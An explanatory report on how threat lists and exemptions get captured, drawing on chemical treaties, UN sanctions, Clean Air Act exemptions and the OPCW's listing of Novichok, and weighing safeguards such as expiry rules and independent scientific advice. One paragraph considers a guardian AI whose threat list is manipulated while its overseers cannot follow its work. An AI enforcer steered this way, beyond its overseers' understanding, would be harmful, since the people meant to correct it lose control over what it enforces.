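# Safeguards against capture of threat lists and exemptions

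## What are threat lists and exemptions, and how can they be captured?

A threat list is an official list of substances, persons, technologies or acts that an enforcer must treat as dangerous. The enforcer is the body that acts on the list, such as a customs service, an environmental agency or an international inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a threat list in its schedules of toxic chemicals, and the United Nations Security Council keeps lists of people and companies whose assets member states must freeze. An exemption permits something the threat list otherwise forbids, for a named party or use. Most threat lists come with exemptions because dangerous things are often useful.

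A threat list saves enforcers from having to judge every danger afresh, but it also gives outsiders something worth controlling. Capture means shifting a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards a narrower one. A threat list is a convenient target because changing one line changes what every inspector does the next day.

### A list with three entries

Suppose that a small country's chemical inspectorate works from this list:

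| Substance | Danger | Who holds an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Rat fumigant | Kills people who sleep near treated grain | Nobody |
| Paint stripper | Damages the liver | The naval dockyard, until 2028 |
| Sterilising gas | Causes cancer | Northside Hospital, for instruments that heat would ruin |

An inspector who finds a drum of the stripper in a garage seizes it, but one who finds the same drum at the dockyard checks the date and moves on. Neither asks how bad the stripper is for the liver, because whoever wrote the list has already decided that. The list's writer therefore directs the inspectors without having to bribe or even meet them.

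Such a list can be too strict or too loose, and the fault can lie in its entries or in its exemptions. That makes four ways to capture it:

1. List a harmless rival. A new firm sells a citrus-based stripper that hurts nobody. The maker of the old stripper, which still supplies the dockyard, talks the inspectorate into listing the citrus one as well.
2. Omit a real danger. A wood preservative is poisoning wells, but the country's biggest timber firm makes it, and it never reaches the list. This is a wrongful omission: a real danger stays off the list because someone benefits from its absence.
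3. Exempt a friend. A furniture factory gets leave to use the old stripper because its owner is close to the minister.
4. Refuse a deserving applicant. A second hospital asks to use the sterilising gas, with the same instruments and the same ventilation as Northside. Northside would rather remain the only place in the region that can do these operations, and the inspectorate turns the second hospital away.

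### Why exemptions hide better than entries

Anyone can read the list. The citrus firm will notice within a day that its product is on it, and villagers with bad wells can check it and find the wood preservative missing. The furniture factory's permission to use the stripper doesn't change the list, so a citizen who checks the law will see that the stripper is banned and conclude that the factory cannot be using it.

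An American agency that wants to amend a rule must usually publish a proposal and take public comments, but it can often grant an exemption without doing either. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, addressed this problem in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). It accepted that agencies need the flexibility for emergencies and for cases that a general rule fits badly. But it warned that excusing some parties and not others can create the appearance, "or perhaps even reality", of bias. ACUS advised agencies that keep granting similar exemptions to consider revising the rule instead, partly because revision is more transparent. It also recommended that agencies announce how long each exemption lasts and publish written reasons where practicable. These recommendations are not binding, and they leave agencies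 considerable discretion.

A recent American case shows how much an exemption can do while the rule stays in force. Under Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers hazardous air pollutants, the president may exempt a plant from a standard for up to two years if the technology to comply is not available and national security favours the exemption, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*. The president can extend the exemption for up to two more years. In March 2025 the EPA opened a mailbox for exemption requests covering nine sets of 2024 rules on coal plants, chemical works, copper smelters and other sources.

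*Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports that an email was enough to apply for an exemption and that, by the EPA's own account, its air quality experts played no meaningful role in choosing who got one. According to Lipton and Joselow (2026), in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico had received exemptions by October 2026. The chemical industry had previously tried to change the rules themselves by pleading with officials, suing and going to Congress, but had mostly lost.

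The White House published the proclamations that granted the exemptions, so outsiders could learn fairly quickly who had one. Finding out what the companies had said to get an exemption took longer and required lawyers. Olalde obtained some 3,000 pages of emails through public records requests. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, asked for the records in March and sued in April after the agency missed its legal deadline, according to EDF's *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute*.

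A wrongful refusal leaves even less evidence. The second hospital does not operate, and its patients travel or go without. Neither the list nor the roll of exemptions records the hospital's request, so a reviewer would learn of the refusal only if the hospital complained.

### What counts as capture

Scholars have argued about regulatory capture since the 1950s, often using the term loosely. Carpenter and Moss (2014) set out to tighten it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. By their definition, capture occurs when regulation, "in law or application", repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated firms, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The phrase "in law or application" covers exemptions from a threat list as well as entries on it. Carpenter and Moss refer to industry for convenience, but allow that a trade union or an activist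 group could also capture regulation.

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture must show three things: a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat, a shift in policy away from that interest, and intentional action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. The furniture factory's owner may well be a friend of the minister, but friendship supplies only a motive. Carpenter and Moss make the same complaint about a famous letter of 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would in time come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it establishes only that one interested observer predicted it.

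The Clean Air Act exemptions meet this standard fairly well. The companies plainly acted, and the relief followed. Lipton and Joselow found that the necessary equipment was readily accessible and that the national security claims had little supporting detail, which undercuts the official account of the public interest. However, Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have approved is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own, and an elected president signed these exemptions, so the case could reasonably be classified either way.

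### Weak rules, closed doors and shared outlooks

The older literature, above all the economist George Stigler's work in the 1970s, dealt with what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which established firms acquire regulation and use it to keep competitors out. Listing the citrus stripper and refusing the second hospital are examples. Corrosive capture instead makes rules less strict or less costly than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. The missing wood preservative and the furniture factory's permission are examples of this kind. In *Conclusion*, the volume's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is now probably much more common than entry-barrier capture.

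An exemption can weaken a rule and also give its holder an advantage over competitors who must obey it. If a furniture factory is allowed to use a cheap paint stripper that its competitors are banned from using, it may prefer keeping the exemption to having the ban repealed, and it has a reason to defend the ban for everyone else.

In cultural capture, officials favour an industry because they have come to share its view of the world, without taking a bribe or expecting a job. This can lead to any of the four abuses. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes three routes. Regulators trust people they regard as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially.

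One of Kwak's cases closely resembles an exemption. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank for charging late fees that she said broke California law. During the suit, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That left Citibank subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. An honest official could have believed in the rule, since freeing banks from fifty sets of fee restrictions might make credit cheaper. To explain why arguments of this kind kept winning, Kwak points to the movement of staff between regulators and banks (148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010). Kwak also tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to someone he took for an official of the new consumer bureau.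 The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regular regulator.

The idea that a shared outlook can sway policy is more intuitive than it is well supported. Kwak relies on experiments, including one in which Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than outsiders. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that such influences decided a policy. Carpenter and Moss do not lower their standard because proof is difficult. They count a shared outlook as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to create it.

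### How much capture is too much?

Suppose the inspectorate really is captured. Should the country abolish it? Moss and Carpenter answer with a simple sum. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss due to capture. Let η (eta) be a threshold, the net benefit below which the regulation is not worth having. Capture is strong if

B − K − C < η

and weak otherwise. Take a benefit of 10, a cost of 4 and a threshold of 0. Without capture the regulation is worth 6. A capture loss of 3 leaves 3, so the capture is weak, and the public still gains from having the rule. A loss of 7 leaves −1, so the capture is strong, and the public would do better with no rule or with a completely new one. The dividing line is a loss of 6.

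Strength in this sense differs from how far the industry has got its way, as some more numbers show (the threshold is 0 throughout):

| Benefit | Cost | Capture loss | What is left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Weak |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | −1 | Strong |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | Strong |
| 1,000 | 4 | 900 | 96 | Weak |

The bottom row matters most for threat lists. Where the listed dangers are catastrophic, the benefit of having any list at all is so large that capture could destroy nine tenths of that benefit and still count as weak. The test is therefore a poor guide to how worried one should be about capture, though it is a good guide to whether one should scrap a regulation.

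Moss and Carpenter report that credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find, and they suspect that it is quite rare. Several of their contributors reexamined well-known cases and found less capture than is usually claimed. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the incumbent stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

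It is unclear how well this supports the claim that strong capture is "rare". Wallach objects in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that hardly any case could meet so demanding a definition without controversy, and the editors concede in a footnote that proof is hard to find even for their best candidate, the old Civil Aeronautics Board. If almost nothing can qualify as proven capture, a shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that capture is rare. It is safer to conclude that strong capture is rarely proven. The related claim that some agencies resist industry much better than others has firmer support, and it is the one that matters for designing safeguards.

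### Remedies

Deregulation was long the preferred remedy for capture. Wallach notes that it served the public well in air travel, trucking and long-distance telephony. It has little to offer for threat lists, because nobody wants to abolish a list of nerve agents, even if it has been captured.

The other remedies that Moss and Carpenter collect keep the regulation in place. Some change who takes part in regulating. Legislators can divide an industry's oversight among several regulators, so that a firm must win over more than one, though in complicated fields this may leave each regulator less expert and more dependent on the industry. Agencies can take public comment before they make a rule, give consumers formal representation, cultivate diverse and independent experts, or appoint internal devil's advocates. Other remedies put outside pressure on the regulator through the press, the courts,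 and a central office that checks each rule's costs against its benefits. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz would have that office also examine failures to act, the only proposal in the collection aimed directly at wrongful omission.

The evidence for these remedies is mostly case studies of American agencies. Mine safety inspectors became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Three public health agencies with strong scientific staffs kept more distance from industry than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. That is suggestive, but the agencies differ in many other ways, and Moss and Carpenter themselves say research on prevention is at an early stage.

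Tai argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that insulating regulators from industry reduces the information they receive. Firms know things that regulators do not, and they pay to produce information partly because it may sway the outcome. This concern applies to threat lists, since the timber firm probably has the best data on its own preservative. Instead of insulating regulators, Tai would start with a policy biased against industry and let firms argue it back towards the middle. For instance, a statute could include a harsh rule that takes effect if the regulator misses a deadline.

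Five safeguards recur in arms control, chemicals treaties, sanctions and ordinary regulation, and each would bite on a different part of the invented list.

- Under an expiry rule the dockyard's exemption ends in 2028 unless someone decides to renew it, whereas under mandatory review officials must re-examine it at fixed intervals but it stands if they decide nothing.
- Independent scientific advice puts the question of the poisoned wells to people who work for neither the timber firm nor the minister.
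- A public register, which is a published record of who holds which exemption, on what grounds and until when, would show the furniture factory's competitors what it had obtained.
- A challenge right is a formal power to contest a listing, an omission or an exemption and to receive a reasoned answer, and the second hospital could use one.
- Rules on appointment settle who may keep the list in the first place, and what ties to the affected firms disqualify them.

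Capture would be more dangerous with a proposed guardian AI, such as the AI Nanny, which would be more capable than people and have limited authority to prevent catastrophic threats. Anyone who manipulated its threat list or exemptions would be directing an enforcer far more effective than any inspectorate, and the people meant to direct and correct it might not understand its work well enough to notice.

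## Does it help to make listings and exemptions expire?

Expiry rules, often called sunset clauses, can involve the same dates, forms and officials as mandatory reviews, but they differ in the default, which is what happens to an entry when nobody reaches a decision. If the invented inspectorate forgets about the naval dockyard's exemption in 2028, the exemption ends under an expiry rule but continues under mandatory review.

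### How long a bad exemption lasts

The furniture factory whose owner is close to the minister might have an exemption that comes up for renewal every five years. If each renewal decision ends the exemption with probability p, it lasts 1/p terms on average, or 5/p years.

| Rule | Chance of ending each time | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| Stays unless officials remove it, which they do one time in five | 0.2 | 25 years |
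| Lapses unless renewed, and the factory wins half its renewals | 0.5 | 10 years |
| Lapses unless renewed, and the factory wins nine renewals in ten | 0.1 | 50 years |

An exemption that expires every five years can thus outlast one that only comes up for review, and on average it will if the holder wins more than 80% of its renewals. If holders won 90% of renewals, about 35% of these exemptions would still be in force after fifty years. How well expiry works therefore depends on how renewals are decided. For instance, the Clean Air Act exemptions lapse after two years, but the president who grants them can also extend them.

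The default matters because officials often make no decision. Suppose the inspectorate reaches a decision only half the time, and rules against the factory in 40% of its decisions. Under mandatory review, the exemption ends with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which gives the 25 years in the table. Under expiry, it also ends whenever the inspectorate fails to decide, so the probability rises to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the exemption lasts about seven years on average. The whole difference comes from these failures to decide, since the exemption would last 12.5 years under both rules if the inspectorate always reached a decision and ruled the same way under either.

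The same reasoning counts against letting entries on the threat list expire. If the rat fumigant dropped off the list every five years unless somebody renewed its entry, it would become legal whenever the inspectorate was too busy to do so. It would then be wrongly omitted without anyone having lobbied for it. This is a good reason to let exemptions expire but to keep listings in place and review them.

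### Expiry in the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention draws the line in roughly that place. It is a treaty on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years, travel long distances and build up in fatty tissue. Annex A lists chemicals for elimination and Annex B lists chemicals for restriction. A listing has no expiry date, but an exemption normally does. Article 4, which the secretariat reprints in the Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, works as follows:

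1. A state registers by notifying the secretariat in writing. It can choose only from the types of exemption that the annexes already list.
2. The registration expires five years after the treaty takes effect for that chemical, unless the state named an earlier date or obtains an extension.
3. A state that wants longer must justify its continuing need in a report. The report is due at least 12 months before the last Conference of the Parties (the treaty's governing meeting, held about every two years) that falls before the expiry date. The secretariat collects comments and circulates its own review, including of alternatives, three months before the meeting.
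4. The conference may extend the exemption by up to five years. If it does not, the exemption lapses.
5. Once no state holds a particular type of exemption, no state may register for it again.

The exemption period starts when the treaty takes effect for the chemical, so a state that registers late gets less time. Under the closure rule in the last step, a use that every government has given up cannot come back through the register. The annexes of the Stockholm Convention (2019) still list six permitted uses for the insecticide chlordane, including as an additive in plywood glue, but these no longer have any effect. The conference applied the rule to further exemptions in 2025, according to ECOLEX's *Exemptions* (2025), an entry in a database of environmental law.

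On paper the early record is excellent. The treaty took effect in May 2004, and the first exemptions fell due five years later. A conference decision on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties, notes the cancellation of every specific exemption in the register for the original chemicals. It also notes that, polychlorinated biphenyls aside, the exemptions then in the annexes would be unavailable after 17 May 2009. (The procedure for reviewing extensions had an expiry date of its own, which the same decision moved to 2015. The procedure is now open-ended.)

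However, these were easy cases. The treaty began with twelve chemicals that the world had mostly phased out already, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), so expiry removed exemptions that few holders still wanted. That is useful because later applicants could take advantage of unused exemptions, but it is little evidence of what happens when a holder fights to keep one.

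Only one state has asked to extend an exemption in more than twenty years, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. The Republic of Korea wanted to keep using two fluorinated chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, in foam for fighting fuel fires. The campaign network IPEN objected in its *Quick Views for the Conferences of the Parties* (2025) that fluorine-free foams were available and worked just as well. The European Commission supported Korea in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), arguing that the country needed more time to finish its phase-out. The conference extended both exemptions by four years, to June 2030.

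Holders won the only contested renewal so far, but one case is almost no evidence of whether the renewal rate is nearer to 50% or 90%. It is also unclear why there have been so few requests. The twelve-month deadline and the written justification may deter weak applicants, as intended, or applicants may have found that they can get what they want earlier.

### Asking for more at the start

There is considerable evidence that exemptions under the Stockholm Convention have multiplied. Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* reports a count by IPEN, which found that 18 chemicals or classes of chemicals were added to Annex A in 2001–11 and only eight in 2012–22, yet the second decade brought more exemptions. IPEN is not neutral, since it wants exemptions abolished, and some of the growth may reflect real need, because newer chemicals are used in more products than the old pesticides were. But requests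 have also grown during negotiations. At the 2025 conference, exemptions for the insecticide chlorpyrifos rose from seven to 22, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. In *Loopholes for DecaBDE and SCCPs Undercut Treaty Additions*, IPEN criticizes governments for attaching many exemptions to the listing of short-chain chlorinated paraffins when the treaty's scientific committee had recommended none.

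Initial exemptions have also become longer. Article 4 sets a term of five years, but the conference can write a later date into the listing. It did so in 2025 for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a family of chemicals used in plastics and metalworking. South Africa's environment department set out the terms for local firms in *Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions* (2026). The exemption for metalworking fluids lasts until 2036, and the one for devices that make smoke, light or sound for military purposes lasts until 2041. The European Commission had wanted exemptions lasting up to 2046 for some spare parts.

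A grant from 2025 to 2041 lasts 16 years. A holder who started with five years would need about a 69% chance of winning each renewal to average 16 years (5/0.31 is roughly 16), and would have to justify itself each time, so it is much better off asking for 16 years at the outset. The conference promised to revisit the need for some of these exemptions from its fifteenth meeting onwards, but under this kind of mandatory review, an exemption continues if the reviewers reach no decision.

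One of the new exemptions, for coatings and paint used to repair space and defence equipment, has no firm end date. It may last until the equipment goes out of service, "subject to review" by the conference no later than 2041. This exemption replaces expiry with review in a treaty that people often cite for its expiry rule, and the change does not appear in Article 4.

In 2025 the conference reopened a listing to add an exemption for the first time. The listing was for UV-328, which protects plastics and paints from sunlight. The conference had listed it in 2023 with exemptions for several sectors, but none for aircraft. During the scientific review, the airline industry had wrongly assured the committee that it was already moving to alternatives for certain tapes and adhesives. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, UV-328 later turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than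 60 countries. Since there was no aircraft exemption to extend, Ethiopia proposed amending the listing, and the conference agreed.

IPEN and Alaska Community Action on Toxics (2025) argued that the aerospace industry took part in the review from the beginning and had several chances to raise the problem. They also said that reopening the decision would penalise firms that had already switched and signal to everyone else that no listing is final. The European Commission says nobody knew of the need in 2023. The quantities were tiny, at 8 or 9 grams per aircraft and roughly 35 kilograms in all. Several states had opted out of the whole UV-328 listing to avoid breaking the treaty when their aircraft arrived, so refusing to reopen the decision might have lost more protection than it saved.

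On that evidence, exempting the tapes and adhesives looks more like an embarrassing mistake than capture, at least by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who require intentional action by the industry against the public interest. The final text also exempts polyurethane coatings on aircraft, which is harder to defend. Ethiopia had not asked for this exemption, and IPEN says that negotiators added it behind closed doors without a documented explanation, and that it could multiply the use of UV-328 by 200.

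To limit the damage, the conference decided that the new exemption "shall in any case expire" by the end of 2030, asked states that use it to report every year, and strongly urged all states not to use the amendment procedure this way again. But that appeal is not binding, and states can now cite this case as a precedent.

An easier way for a government to avoid the expiry of exemptions is to never accept the ban, since it then needs no exemption. India and nearly 20 other countries accept a new listing only if they choose to ratify it, according to Down To Earth.

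### Threat lists under mandatory review

The best numbers on listings come from the UN Security Council's list of people and groups associated with Al-Qaida and, at the time, the Taliban. States must freeze their assets, bar them from travel and deny them arms. Entries have no expiry date. A committee of the Council's 15 members manages the list. Its reviews were voluntary at first and later became compulsory. Under the committee's 2007 guidelines, any member could ask it to review an entry that nobody had updated for four years. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2010) states that 115 entries qualified and the committee examined two of them.

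Resolution 1822 of 2008 then ordered a review of every name. The committee sent 1,540 requests for information to governments, received 1,227 replies and held 40 meetings. It went through all 488 names:

| Outcome | Names |
|---|---|
| Listing confirmed | 380 |
| Removed | 45 |
| Decision postponed | 63 |

Making the review compulsory made a difference, but names still stayed on the list by default. The committee kept a name if even one member objected to its removal, or while it waited for more information. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Al-Qaida and Taliban Sanctions Committee Concludes Review* (2010) announced that the listing remained appropriate for 443 entries, which included 63 names on which the committee had reached no decision as well as the 380 it had confirmed.

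The committee learned that 32 of the 111 listed organisations no longer existed, and removed three of them. It also removed eight dead people, but kept 45 others whom the list itself or at least one government had reported dead, because it wanted a death certificate or similar proof. It had reason to be cautious, because nine people believed dead turned out to be alive. But if unfinished paperwork can keep a defunct organisation on the list, the committee will also be slow to remove an innocent person whom some government wants to keep there.

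Influence decided the contested cases as much as evidence did. The committee's chair, Thomas Mayr-Harting, told reporters that the chances of removing a name were limited if the country that had proposed listing it had not changed its opinion. Each removal was "a political decision based on a political process", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Security Council Al-Qaida and Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2010). Support from a powerful country did not guarantee removal, however. The Council's permanent members backed 123 of the 161 proposals for removal, and their proposals were rejected more often than anyone else's.

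The first review removed 45 of 488 names, or about 9%. If that rate held at the three-yearly reviews the Council ordered next, the average name would stay listed for more than thirty years. The rate may well not hold, because a first review clears a backlog and listed people can now also petition an Ombudsperson. A long listing can also be justified. Sayf al-Adl, once responsible for Osama bin Laden's security, was listed in January 2001 and stayed on the list after reviews in 2010, 2019 and 2022. Few people would want his listing to expire just because a review ran late.

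Less public information is available about later reviews. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends Four Entries* (2026) covers four entries, three of which were reviewed under resolution 2368 of 2017. Those reviews ended between December 2019 and November 2021, and all three entries stayed on the list. Because the announcement includes only entries that are still listed, it can't be used to calculate a removal rate. Removal can be slow even when nobody is defending the entry. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Four Entries* (2019) reports that four names were removed in February 2019, at the request of the states that had proposed them, after an annual review dated 2016.

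Expiry would have removed the defunct organisations. But the committee works by consensus, so any member who prefers the default outcome can block a change to it. At present one member can keep an innocent person on the list, and if names lapsed unless the committee renewed them, one member could free a dangerous ally by objecting to the renewal. Anyone choosing between expiry and review therefore needs to know the voting rule first. A majority vote on renewal would reduce both risks, though members of the Security Council are reluctant to give up their vetoes.

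The American list of select agents is subject to mandatory review under a simpler decision rule. It names the germs and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal registration and security checks. The health and agriculture departments must review the list at least every two years, and an agent stays listed unless they remove it. In rules published in December 2024, they removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, bison and pigs. Researchers had complained for years that the security rules were delaying vaccine research. In both this case and the UN's, entries left the list when someone with standing pushed for removal. A review date gives such people an occasion to push, but it doesn't ensure that they exist.

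### Sunset laws and anti-dumping duties

American states have tried setting expiry dates for whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and roughly three dozen states had one within a few years. Under these laws, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. Legislatures have continued most of the agencies they reviewed, often with changes, and most of those closed were small boards. Around a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. The number of closures is a poor measure of success, since a useful agency ought to survive and an agency may reform itself because its closing date is approaching.

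Anti-dumping duties are closer to threat lists. A country imposes them on imports that it judges to be unfairly cheap, and the domestic producers who benefit have a strong reason to keep them. World Trade Organization rules end each duty after five years unless the authorities find that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur. The duty may remain in force during their review. In the United States, a duty ends promptly if no domestic producer responds to the notice of review. If a producer does respond, the Commerce Department almost always finds that dumping would be likely. A second body, the International Trade Commission, decides whether injury would be likely too. Some American duties from the 1980s were still in force four decades later.

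This resembles the Stockholm record. Expiry works well for clearing away what nobody wants any more, but much less well against an organised beneficiary. The American arrangement does have one feature worth copying, since a single office friendly to the beneficiary cannot renew a duty alone.

### Does expiry just give lobbyists another chance?

Critics of expiry say that it gives lobbyists a new chance to influence the decision at every renewal. The furniture factory will remember its renewal date, hire someone to prepare for it and perhaps donate to the minister's party beforehand, while the neighbours who breathe its fumes probably won't know the date. Politicians might also like short terms, because a beneficiary whose permission is always about to run out has to keep them happy.

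Expiry dates can also give politicians leverage on unrelated matters. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without passing a bill to keep the state's medical board and other bodies in existence. Nobody involved had seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor had used the bill as leverage for other measures, including one on who could use which public bathrooms. The governor had to call a special session, at which legislators renewed the board and the bathroom measure failed.

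For threat lists, this objection seems to me decisive in most cases. The Texas episode shows that anyone able to stall a decision can use the public's protection as leverage. The timber firm would only need to delay the decision, not prove its wood preservative safe.

The objection is much weaker for exemptions. A permanent exemption also attracts lobbyists, and they have to win only once. If the exemption expires, the factory must win at every renewal, its competitors and neighbours can object each time, and delay hurts the factory. This reply depends on renewal being a real contest. Where the holder wins nine times in ten, the critics are right that expiry adds expense and little else.

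The Stockholm record suggests ways to tighten the rule. IPEN proposes limiting the first grant of an exemption to five years, requiring industry to prove that it cannot substitute the chemical, and having the conference schedule an evaluation before it extends any exemption. The five-year cap would stop governments from using the route they used in 2025.

Limiting the number of renewals would shorten exemptions even more. If the furniture factory won nine renewals in ten but could renew only once, its exemption would last 9.5 years on average instead of 50. But Northside Hospital, which really needs its sterilising gas, would lose it after ten years whatever the evidence. A body that can set such a limit can also usually amend it, as the aircraft industry found with UV-328.

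## Can independent scientists keep a threat list honest?

An expiry date forces officials to decide, but they still have to find out whether a substance is dangerous and whether its holder could manage without it. How much independent scientists can help depends on what they can learn and what officials do with their advice.

### The board that advises the chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The strictest part of the Convention's threat list, Schedule 1, covers the most toxic chemicals that states are known to have developed as weapons, along with key ingredients for making them.

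Article VIII of the Convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board. According to OPCW's *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication*, 25 experts from member states serve on the Board as individuals and don't speak for their governments. They advise the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff and passes their reports to member states with a response. The Board also surveys new science and technology before the treaty's review conference every five years.

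The Board can recommend that states consider changing the list, but only a member state can propose a change. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, follows one such proposal through the procedure:

1. A state submits a proposal, and the Director-General evaluates it.
2. The Executive Council, on which 41 states sit, recommends adopting or rejecting it.
3. Every member state then has 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
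4. If even one state objects, the proposal goes to the full Conference of the States Parties, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

One state can therefore delay a change but cannot block it alone, unlike a member of the Security Council's sanctions committee.

### Novichok

Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and outsiders had been writing about them since at least the mid-1990s. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemical weapons scientist turned whistleblower, published structures for them in a 2008 book. The Board took up the subject in 2011 while preparing for a review conference. Kelle recounts that it found no data that could confirm the claims. Publications disagreed about the structures, and nobody had published verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them or how to treat victims. Schedule 1 was not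 amended at the time.

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with one of these agents in Salisbury, England. Britain told the OPCW that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, which Russia denied. In April, Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change to the list. But no state filed the formal proposal that the treaty requires. Kelle thinks the governments calling for a draft had not fully realized they needed to file one.

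In May the Director-General asked the Board for advice and the member states for information. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent papers and patents that Russian officials had already cited to suggest that Western countries might have invented the agents. Kelle points out that the documents could not support that claim. The Board replied on 3 July, three days after a second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury, from which one victim died. It recommended that states consider listing the new agents and urged them to share what they knew, but it still could not verify any of the published claims.

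Two rival proposals followed:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly propose listing two families of chemicals |
| November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of its own |
| January 2019 | The Council backs the joint proposal, and Russia dissociates itself from the consensus without opposing it |
| February 2019 | The Council votes down Russia's package, largely because one of the five groups does not meet the criteria for Schedule 1 |
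| April 2019 | Just inside the 90 days, Russia objects to the joint proposal and Burundi objects to the rejection of Russia's |
| November 2019 | After Russia drops the disputed group, the Conference adopts everything else by consensus |
| June 2020 | The changes take effect |

According to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019), the Director-General told the Board that these were the first proposals in the Convention's history to add new families of nerve agents.

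The joint proposal covered far more chemicals than Russia's. It left four parts of the molecule open to variation. Kelle counts 880 options for each of two parts and 386,760 combinations for the other pair, which gives about 300 billion possible chemicals (880 × 880 × 386,760), not counting ring-shaped variants. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven chemicals. Russia reasonably objected that some chemicals in the broad families might not be very toxic, but a narrow definition leaves many more close relatives off the list.

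Even the broad definition did not cover the nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. The OPCW collected samples at Germany's request, and the analysis found that the agent combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

Using it was still illegal, because the Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon when someone uses it to harm people, whether or not it is on a schedule. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The general ban limits the damage from leaving a chemical off the schedules, and it would be worth copying in other threat lists.

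An earlier listing probably would not have stopped the Salisbury attack, since whoever carried it out was already breaking the law, but it might have left people better prepared. Laboratories rely on reference data to identify a sample, and the OPCW added such data on the new agents to its analytical database only after the listing.

### Independent but uninformed

There is no sign that anyone captured the Board. Its members looked into the right question seven years before Salisbury, but their independence did not give them access to anything beyond the published literature. Anyone who wanted to keep the agents off the list only had to stay silent. Once three governments made a formal proposal, adoption took 13 months. Most of the delay came earlier, while those who knew the facts withheld them.

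According to some reports, governments even discouraged discussion of the agents before the attack. These reports rest on leaked American cables from 2009, in which Washington reportedly told its diplomats to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's book and to discourage others from doing so. The reports are best treated as unconfirmed, and the case against relying on advisers alone does not depend on them.

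A government could also have had a legitimate reason for silence. Knowing the structure of a nerve agent helps anyone who wants to make it, and delegates often raised this worry in 2018 and 2019. The Board itself asked states to share information in a way that kept the risk low. The omission is well documented, but it is less certain that it was wrongful and made for someone's benefit. The best support for that charge is Britain's accusation, which Russia rejects, that Russia had failed for years to declare its programme.

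The joint proposal is poor evidence of what anyone knew in 2011, including whether Western governments knew more than they had told the Board. Three of those governments could define the agents in October 2018, although the Board could not verify them in July. But by October Britain had samples from Salisbury and could have shared its findings with its allies.

### When governments add to the scientists' list

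The Stockholm Convention's scientists have a wider job than the OPCW's Board, which has no comparable role in deciding who needs an exemption. Any member state can propose a chemical for listing. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee then checks whether it lasts, spreads, builds up in living things and does harm. Next, the committee assesses the risk more fully and looks at ways to control the chemical, including alternatives to it. Finally, it recommends whether to list the chemical and which exemptions, if any, users need.

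The committee's wider job matters because interested parties have the most room to exaggerate when they say how much a chemical is needed. A laboratory can measure how long an insecticide lasts in soil without asking the manufacturer. But to find out whether farmers could manage without it, the committee has to ask governments and companies, and they can mislead it, as the airline industry did over UV-328.

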